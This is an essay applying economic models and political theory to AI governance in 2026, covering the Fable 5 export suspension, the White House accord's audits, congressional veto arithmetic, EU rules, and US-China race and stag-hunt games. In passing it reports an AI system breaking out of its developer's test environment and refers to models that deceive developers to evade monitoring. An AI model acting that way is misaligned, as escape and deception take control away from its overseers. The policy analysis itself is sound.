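On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. According to its statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

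The immediate cause of the shutdown was therefore an export control, which restricts what foreigners may receive. The concern behind the control is less clear because the government did not explain it in the letter. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July as part of an agreement with the government. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

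Pigou's theory fits the directive less well than it fits the June order. A government that wanted to prevent misuse in general would have restricted dangerous requests from anyone, since Americans can also attack computer networks. A restriction by nationality makes more sense if officials were thinking about foreign powers. Lobbying is an even weaker explanation, because the government took a leading developer's best product away from its customers only ten days after the industry had won a shorter review.

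The events of June showed that the government can use a directive to take a model off the market. Some people have concluded that developers now need federal approval in practice before they release a model, but that remains unconfirmed. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the aims of the June order. In November Amodei was still asking for a regulator that could ban the release of a dangerous model, and he would have had little reason to ask if release already needed a permit. Developers may nevertheless wait for officials to signal that they have no objection, because they have seen what happened to Fable 5. In that case the threat of another directive would slow releases without any rule that companies, voters or courts could examine.

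### An accord without a speed limit

Trump went on dismissing the danger in public. He called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for the fears that followed the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recounts. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies. It asks each company for four things:

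- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

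Because the accord leaves the reward for speed unchanged, Gan predicts that it will not slow development. Its audits could still reduce danger, for instance by making safety research more productive. Gan tests a 25 percent improvement in that productivity. If developers kept their speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond by raising research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit and leaves the risk at 66 percent.

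The audits could also lead developers to do more safety work. In Gan's model, when safety work's share of computing power rises from 5 to 25 percent, the risk is 54 percent in a race and 4 percent under a common rule. The rule alone lowers the risk to 6 percent, so speed matters much more than safety effort in this model. That result depends on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge accumulates mainly with time, so it grows only about 1.6 times as fast when safety work gets five times as much computing power.

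The model does not include auditors who find a dangerous fault and persuade a company to fix it, and Gan says that it does not measure how well monitoring works. Such an auditor could prevent a disaster without slowing anyone down. The accord makes this less likely than it might be, because it does not require companies to publish what their auditors find. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, outside evaluators help by showing rivals what a company is doing, which an unpublished audit would not do.

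Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai heads a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the problem is real, because an auditor has a reason not to upset a company that chooses and pays it.

Gan's prediction is hard to test so far, because a fair test would compare the signers' speed with how fast they would have moved without the accord, which nobody can observe. Two months after signing, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, but it cited its own security and alignment work as the reasons.

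### Why the White House chose audits

Economics can explain part of why the White House chose audits instead of a limit on the speed of AI development. A voluntary agreement can contain only what its least willing signer accepts. Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers use to train models, would lose sales if they slowed down, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied two weeks earlier that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. An accord that limited speed would probably have had fewer than six signatures.

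But a government can compel developers instead of asking for their signatures. This administration had shown it was willing to do so in June, when it used a directive to shut off Anthropic's models. The most plausible reason it chose a voluntary accord is political. The election was five weeks away, many voters were worried about AI, and Trump wanted data centres built quickly. With an accord, he could show that he had acted without slowing an industry he wanted to grow. The summer's accidents and the developers' own calls for pacing had also made it harder to do nothing.

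Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton said of the danger that "the risk of not being first is high". The other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports. A capture theorist would point to Kupor's appointment because Andreessen Horowitz has helped fund the campaign against state AI laws, but we can't infer from his past employer what he will recommend.

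Members of the force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it plans to keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. A company that misses one may be embarrassed and might fear what else the administration could do to it, but the accord itself contains no penalty.

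### A new Congress and an old veto

Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November elections. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports much stricter AI laws, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash. He cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. About 67 percent say AI is advancing too quickly, and 2 percent say too slowly.

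Congress may not enact a strict law, even though a simple theory of democracy would predict one from those figures. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Trump, who opposes binding regulation, could then veto it, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to pass the Senate, but 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Wiblin thinks the bill could probably get 60 votes, but that the larger majorities would be hard to reach without weakening it.

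Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) sets out a model of this problem. Suppose that strictness runs from 0 to 10, the present law is at 1, and the president wants to keep it there. Most members of Congress want 8, and every legislator votes for a bill that is closer to what they want than the present law is. The senator whose vote would be the 60th wants 5, and supports a bill at 8 because it is 3 away from 5, while the present law is 4 away. The senator whose vote would be the 67th wants 3 and will accept only a bill below 5. If the president will veto the bill, the majority therefore has to weaken it from 8 to just under 5, because it needs 67 votes instead of 60, even though nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

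Congress can also act in ways that a veto does not easily stop. Wiblin suggests attaching measures to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to reject, and questioning company staff under oath. He also expects large majorities for protecting model weights from theft and for stricter controls on chip exports to China, and perhaps for protecting whistleblowers. Most of these measures would not limit how fast developers go. One exception would be a pause until a company's weights were secure, which might pass because legislators who care little about losing control of AI still dislike theft by China.

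### How an accident becomes a bill

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a new law becomes possible when, at the same time, officials take a problem seriously, somebody has a proposal ready, and the politics are favourable. An accident can draw attention to a problem, but the attention may fade before anyone has written a law.

The FRONTIER Act fits this account. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a longer draft called the Great American AI Act, then introduced one part of it as a bill about seven weeks later, in late July. The bill would require large frontier developers to have independent audits and publish reports on their safety work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In a statement from Trahan's office, Republican co-sponsor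 Erin Houchin pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week, and said such incidents should not stay secret.

The accident cannot explain what was in the bill, since the draft came first, and it may not explain the date either, because the sponsors had been revising the text for weeks. It did give them a new argument, which made the bill easier to promote. This differs from Pigou's theory, in which a government observes a danger and then designs a remedy for it.

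The FRONTIER Act's remedy resembles the accord's, except that companies would have to comply. Gan notes that turning the accord's four layers into law would still let each developer choose its own speed. By his reasoning, the Act might make development safer without slowing the race.

Laws in California and New York mostly count something as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or loss of property. The longer federal draft does not require actual harm, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, so developers might have to report an escape that hurt nobody, like the one in July. But the draft leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid control or monitoring. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone has proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many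 state laws.

Four months after the accident, Amodei was still asking Congress for a federal law. Kingdon's account allows for this, since two of his three conditions had been met but the president's opposition prevented the third, favourable politics. However, such an account is easier to apply afterwards than to use for forecasting. If the bill had passed in August, we could have said that the accident opened the way for it.

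Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and that changing Trump's mind or overriding his veto will take another event at least as shocking. After a bad enough accident, he expects the public to want interference with AI companies for its own sake, and legislators who know little about AI to join the debate. This is the exception Tan allowed, in which an accident slows developers because governments respond to it. Tan's model cannot show whether governments would pass a good law, a bad one or none.

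### The same companies in Europe

The European Union has binding rules for AI developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) that cover general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's annualized rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

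Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another in both the US and Europe, and their models are equally dangerous in both places. Neither their rivalry nor the danger can therefore explain why the EU has these powers and the US government does not. One possible economic explanation is that most of the cost of strict EU rules falls on foreign shareholders, since only one of the nine companies on the AI Safety Index, Mistral, is European. As this explanation predicts, France and Germany, which had AI companies of their own to protect, argued in 2023 for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models.

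Commercial interests do not easily explain why California passed its own frontier AI law in 2025, while the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so it has more to lose than Europe if strict rules drive developers away. It may have acted anyway because its law requires fairly little, because its Democratic majority faced no hostile veto, or because its voters worry about AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement among different governments on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, a modest requirement that companies could meet without slowing down much.

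Timing also helped the EU. Legislators were already discussing its AI law when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add rules for general-purpose models to an existing bill. Americans who wanted such rules had to start with a new one. The EU also has no president who can veto a law once EU governments and the European Parliament have agreed on it.

The number of people who must agree, and who they are, varies a great deal between the decisions:

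| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain label | The defense secretary | Courts |
| Suspension of a model under export controls | The Commerce Department | Courts |
| Voluntary accord | The president and the companies | Any company, for itself, by not signing |
| Federal safety law | House and Senate | 41 senators, or the president unless two-thirds of both houses override him |
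| Fine under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | EU courts |

Decisions like the label and the suspension are fast and hard to predict because one official can make them, and that official's opinions and temper matter a great deal. A federal law needs agreement from hundreds of people, so one person's resentment could not produce it, though a single objection may be enough to block it. The record in 2026 fits this pattern, since the administration coerced one company twice by executive decision while Congress passed no binding rule for all AI developers.

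### Votes and office as incentives

Economists can reply that politicians respond to incentives too. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that parties choose policies to win elections, much as firms choose products to make money. On this view, explaining the cases above requires a wider economic model that includes votes and office as well as profits. Krehbiel's calculation is an example of such a model.

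The reply can explain why a policy that four in five people want may still fail. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 80 want strict AI rules and 20 don't, but only 3 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 would change their vote over it. A party that adopts the popular policy gains 3 votes and loses 4. If an accident raises the 3 to 10, the party gains 10 and loses 4, although the polls still show 80 to 20. This could explain why politicians respond to shocks more than to polls. The reply also predicts that Republicans in Congress will move towards regulation faster than the White House, since they need to win re-election and the constitution bars Trump from another term.

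However, anyone who makes this reply concedes that competition between developers does not explain these decisions. Companies competed in much the same way before and after the elections. The number of seats each party held changed, and much of that change came from issues other than AI. The model also does not explain what voters want, and their worries about AI did not come from market prices.

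The reply explains the label least well. Hegseth does not run for election, so his main incentive is to keep the president's approval, and Trump had joined him in accusing Anthropic of endangering national security. A dispute over two contract clauses was unlikely to win many votes, and it made Anthropic's app more popular. An economist could say that both men acted rationally because they valued obedience from suppliers or wanted to punish criticism. That may be true, but the explanation then depends on what two particular people wanted. Different people in the same offices, with the same contracts and the same choice of suppliers, might have simply bought from OpenAI and left Anthropic alone.

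## Competition between states

The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic are easier to understand if Pentagon leaders believe that the United States is racing China. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. His reasoning resembles the case for speed in the table for developers A and B, but applies to countries instead of companies.

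### From firms to states

Kenneth Waltz made the comparison in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states, like firms in a market, each look after themselves and together produce results that none of them planned. The hazard externality carries over too, since an AI system that escaped control in China would also endanger Americans. But several things change:

- States want security as well as income. A company can earn a good living in second place, while a government may fear a stronger rival even when its own economy is growing.
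- States can command or restrict their firms.
- States do not go bankrupt. Waltz said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM.
- States have no authority above them. OpenAI and Anthropic can ask Congress for a common rule, but no legislature can impose one on the United States and China.

A government can therefore survive a slowdown more easily than a company can, but it will find it harder to get its rival to slow down too.

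### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models this problem. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from a half to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of disaster.

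A country that accelerates while its rival stays on the baseline path raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but both then end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both stayed on the baseline path.

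If the shared cost c is 3, a country whose rival stays on the baseline gets 6 by staying on it too and only 5 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates bears the shared cost either way, and gets 3 by accelerating but only 1 by staying on the baseline. The model therefore produces a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from a head start exceeds the shared cost.

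The second equilibrium depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. If each accelerating country added its own loss of 3, each would do better by holding back, whatever its rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is again 1 and, in each round without AGI, a country gets 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both accelerate and 2 if it accelerates alone. The countries agree to hold back, and if either breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country can expect 15 by keeping the agreement and about 11 by breaking it. If the chance is 50 percent, it can expect 7 by keeping the agreement and 7.25 by breaking it, because AGI is more likely to arrive before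 the other side can retaliate.

Governments would therefore find an agreement easiest to keep while AGI still seems distant, but that is when they have the least reason to negotiate one. Retaliation also depends on each side noticing that the other has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared belief that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, and a way to verify what each country is doing.

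### When each side prefers restraint

In August 2026 a philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, criticised people who treat the race as a trap that neither country can escape. In its model, nothing changes if neither country builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The first country to build it gains at the other's expense, but if that country loses control of its AI, both suffer a disaster.

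Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing to the rival costs 10, a disaster costs each country 90, and two countries that both build are equally likely to win. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent, the expected payoffs are:

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | US 0, China 0 | US −14, China 5 |
| US builds | US 5, China −14 | US −4.5, China −4.5 |

Each country does better by building whatever the other does. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent, the payoffs become:

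| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | US 0, China 0 | US −26, China −10 |
| US builds | US −10, China −26 | US −18, China −18 |

Now the United States should pause if it expects China to pause, and build if it expects China to build. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Each hunter will chase a rabbit instead if he doubts that the others will help.

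With these payoffs, the game changes when the chance of disaster passes 10 percent. In general, the threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from disaster. The essay quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks mutual deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. By this formula, he would be right only if the value of winning were greater than the harm from disaster.

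The size of the harm from losing to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, so the essay concludes that fear of a Chinese victory cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear still makes restraint harder because the United States must be more confident that China will pause. In the second table, the United States should pause if it thinks China is at least 44 percent likely to pause. If the harm from losing to China were 40 instead of 10, the required likelihood would rise to 67 percent.

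Both governments must also take the danger seriously. If Chinese leaders put the chance of disaster at 5 percent, they would build regardless of what the United States did. If the American government put the chance at 20 percent and knew that China would build, it would build too, because its payoff would be −18 if it built and −26 if it didn't.

The essay's evidence about beliefs comes mostly from company heads. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, but they do not decide for their country. In Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A president who believes that is in the situation the first table describes, even if some of his country's developers think they are in the second.

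### A race without a finish line

Law professors Arbel and Tokson question whether either country can win a lasting prize. They argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge about it spreads too fast for a leader to keep its advantage, unless it uses that advantage to conquer or disable its rival. In RAND's model, second place would then be worth nearly as much as first. If B, the value of second place, is 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating falls from 2 to 0.5, and even a shared cost of 1 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma.

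Their best example is OpenAI's o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also use distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fudan University reports that the White House, in a memorandum, made a similar complaint about "industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China. If American advances reach Chinese companies this quickly, faster progress in the US also speeds up progress in China.

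Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, which depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. The main uncertainty is whether AI that improves AI would let a small lead grow. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit such growth, and point out that China is adding power capacity very quickly. If shortages don't limit it, a lead of a few months could become decisive. Even a rival's temporary lead might worry a defence ministry if it allowed the rival to break into military networks.

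They also argue that belief in a race can create one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more, which the other takes as proof that the threat was real. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In the second payoff table, an American government convinced that China would never pause would have good reason to build, even if China had been willing to pause.

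### How rivalry reaches developers

State rivalry affects AI companies most directly through chip export controls, which work because few suppliers make the necessary equipment. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this concentration with an index that reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Frontier model use scores about 1,150, advanced chip packaging 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips 10,000. China has similar power over some minerals, with gallium production at nearly 9,800. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that restricts chips therefore has to expect retaliation.

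In mid-November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. Exporters will need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that later starts renting Chinese companies more computing power than the limit will need permission for chips it already has.

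The controls could give American developers more time for safety work, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model a developer with a larger lead can be more careful. But they do not lengthen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which can buy the same chips. The controls can still make a common rule for American developers less risky, because China would take longer to catch up while the rule was in force.

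Models that treat a country as a single player also leave out how governments make such rules. The bureau's announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that attribution as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Rivalry between states can also influence safety decisions through military contracts. A department that regards delay as the greater danger will prefer suppliers that deliver quickly and set few limits. Developers then have a reason to move quickly even if their managers have no opinion about China. However, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's refusals, so that dispute doesn't show that the department punished a developer for testing its models too slowly.

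Companies and politicians have also cited competition with China to argue against regulation at home. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of a technology trade group who called the ban "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who warned that separate state laws would slow America down. Advertisements made the same argument. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. The Senate nevertheless removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

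Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race puts real pressure on developers or gives them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. It is hard for outsiders to tell which, because a company under pressure from competition with China would say the same thing to a legislator as one looking for an excuse.

### Safety in China

People who argue that America cannot slow down because of China assume that Chinese developers would ignore safety and press ahead. Those developers' record gives some support to that assumption. DeepSeek received an F on the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6 percent, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

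Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks this is changing. Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model, published in autumn 2026, was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of extreme risks. DeepSeek hired an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

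Moonshot's decision is the clearest example of a developer giving something up, because some customers would have paid for those abilities. Alibaba may have kept its best model closed to earn more from it. A safety report takes time to prepare but need not delay a release. These steps are stronger evidence against the claim that China ignores safety than against the claim that it is racing, because none of them shows that a Chinese developer has slowed its research.

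China's government has moved in the same direction. In September it published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document that now lists loss of control among the risks. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, but Thorbecke notes that they still publicly dismiss warnings of extinction as American fearmongering. She suggests that the Communist Party is too concerned with control to want machines to escape it, a motive that has little to do with the market. If so, China's leaders may want safeguards whether or not the United States adopts any.

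### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists three risks that the two sides considered discussing: failures or loss of control of frontier models, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-weight models. Any of these would harm both governments, so each has a reason to talk even if it doesn't trust the other's intentions.

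The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the leaders set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents at their Washington summit in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked with Vice Premier He Lifeng on a way for the two countries to notify each other of threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Such a channel could matter in an assurance game, because the two governments are more likely to form similar views of the danger if they hear about the same serious accidents. It does not reveal how fast either country is training new models.

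The latest development was a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its own account, China said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Joe Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

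TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or how much human involvement would be enough. The promise also requires little sacrifice, since few leaders want a machine to start a war without their approval. It does not limit the pace of development. Bessent said in the same interview that American developers must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

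### Cause or justification

Security competition causes weak regulation if American officials would have regulated AI more strictly without it, and is merely a justification if they would have made the same decisions anyway. It can be both when some officials fear China and others use that fear to defend decisions they would have made regardless.

Competition between states contributed to some government decisions, though several of them made the rules stricter. The November chip rule exists because of China, and fear of foreign powers probably also prompted the June order against Fable 5. A government worried about a rival has good reason to control who gets chips, models and weights, but less reason to slow its own developers. American policy in 2026 broadly followed this pattern, with binding export controls and a voluntary safety accord.

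Rivalry between states explains the weakness of domestic safety rules less well. In September Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed that it led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. If he believed that, he could have accepted some delay without losing first place. The administration cut 60 days from its review of new models. Keeping those days would have used up about a sixth of a one-year lead, even if the longer review had delayed development as well as sales. Lobbying explains the cut better than fear of China does.

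Chip sales also fit poorly with a belief that the race is decisive. AsiaOne reports that China can still buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, with a licence. Officials might have allowed this to help Nvidia or to keep China dependent on American technology, and China has ordered few H200s because it is developing its own chips. But a government that thought a few months' lead would decide the future would be reluctant to sell its rival any chip that could shorten that lead. Trump also objects to regulation for reasons unrelated to China. In Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology.

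The evidence suggests that security competition strongly influences what the United States controls, and that officials and companies also use it to defend a reluctance to regulate that they would have had anyway. The evidence that it affects safety is strongest in military buying, where Hegseth has openly ranked speed above alignment. It is weaker for civilian rules, because the president's party, his donors and the developers all had other reasons to resist them.

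A verifiable Chinese offer to limit frontier training would provide a better test. Officials who had resisted limits only because of China should then accept them, while those with other reasons would look for new objections. Rules that do not slow anyone down, such as whistleblower protections, provide a test that does not depend on China's actions, because fear of losing the race gives no reason to oppose them. Records of internal discussions would also help, especially if they showed whether officials had estimated how many months a rule would delay development before they rejected it. One could also compare companies' lobbying on different issues. A company that cites China when it opposes a state safety law, but also lobbies to sell advanced chips to China, is probably more worried about its sales than about the race.

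## What an economic model can and cannot explain

A government that fears China and one that uses China as an excuse could pass the same laws. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observed facts, so those facts cannot show which one is right. Explanations based on competition and on company purpose are often equivalent in this way. A developer might drop a safety pledge because a rival was catching up, or because its managers had decided that the pledge made nobody safer. Whether a race model explains such a decision depends partly on what a model is supposed to do, which economists disagree about.

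### Prediction and credible worlds

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions come true, so a theory can pass even if its assumptions are badly wrong. For example, a theory that assumes an expert billiard player works out the angles with complicated formulas will predict his shots well, even though he has never seen the formulas. On this view, the fact that no chief executive has ever calculated a lead or a hurdle does not count against a race model.

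Friedman also thought that part of a theory is saying where it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, another of his examples, works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. Race models fit Anthropic's pledge in February 2026 well and OpenAI's open-ended pause in September badly. But we can't predict whether they will fit the next decision just by listing where they have and haven't fit so far.

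Friedman allowed predictions about the past, as long as the person making them didn't yet know what had happened. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, doesn't meet that condition. It models two firms choosing when to release an AI system, predicts that voluntary commitments will unravel under competitive pressure, and calls Anthropic's change of policy "direct empirical confirmation". The model fits that change, but Qi already knew about it when posting the paper on 31 March. Anthropic had changed its policy on 24 February, and the paper uses the change as an opening illustration.

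*Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) defends models that make no clearly testable predictions, such as Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. The reader spreads two kinds of coin over a chessboard, leaving some squares empty, and moves any coin if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. The coins soon separate into blocks of the same kind, although the rule doesn't require nearly that much separation. Sugden thinks we can learn from this imaginary city as we do from a realistic novel, whose characters never lived but could have. We should be more confident in the result if it still holds when we change the board and the rule.

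A second competitor increases the danger in models of AI races that make quite different assumptions. The effect of further competitors is still disputed. In Qi's model each extra firm brings release forward, which conflicts with Polborn's model. A government could therefore rely on such models more when considering a merger to monopoly than a merger from five firms to four.

### Choosing a model

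Rodrik (2015), in *Economics Rules*, describes economics as a collection of models and says the skill lies in knowing which one applies. In *Second thoughts on economics rules*, he explains that economists rarely reject a model, because one that fails in one setting may work in another.

Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni (2018), in *Modeling model selection in model pluralism*, set out Dani Rodrik's procedure for choosing a model. An economist collects the plausible models, identifies their critical assumptions, and checks those against the case being studied. An assumption is critical if making it more realistic would change the conclusion. In Choi and colleagues' model of release dates, one critical assumption is the share of the market an early seller keeps. Both firms wait if that share is 60 percent, but both release too soon if it is 80 percent.

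The procedure allows four kinds of check, which for a race model would look roughly like this:

- **The assumptions.** Do customers stay with the developer that released first?
- **The mechanism.** Do managers hurry because of a rival? Qi cites the "Code Red" that Sam Altman declared at OpenAI in December 2025, when Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important tests and he moved resources away from other planned products. This is good evidence that a rival's success makes OpenAI hurry, but not that OpenAI tested less.
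- **The main prediction.** Does a developer take fewer precautions when its lead shrinks?
- **Side predictions.** Does a developer test a product for longer when it has no close competitor for that product?

Several models may pass all four. Veit (2021), in *Model diversity and the embarrassment of riches*, discusses the objection that a growing stock of models leaves economists with no way to choose. Rodrik concedes that the problem is real, but replies that models at least let economists agree on what they disagree about. He also accepts that some facts need several models at once, and would explain the rise of American inequality by combining models of trade, technology and institutions.

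Explaining decisions about AI probably takes a combination of models too, such as a race model for Anthropic's pledge and a reputation model for the Pentagon's label. But anyone who can pick a new model for each decision can explain every decision after it happens. Rodrik wants economists to use as few models as they can, and has complained that ideology often replaces analysis when they choose. For example, people may blame regulatory capture because they distrust big companies, or credit Anthropic's sense of purpose because they admire the company.

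### Why this rather than that

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel tells a story in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery shops.

When we ask why something happened, we usually want to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative. Philosophers call the answer a contrastive explanation. A good explanation of why one alternative didn't happen may be useless for explaining why another didn't.

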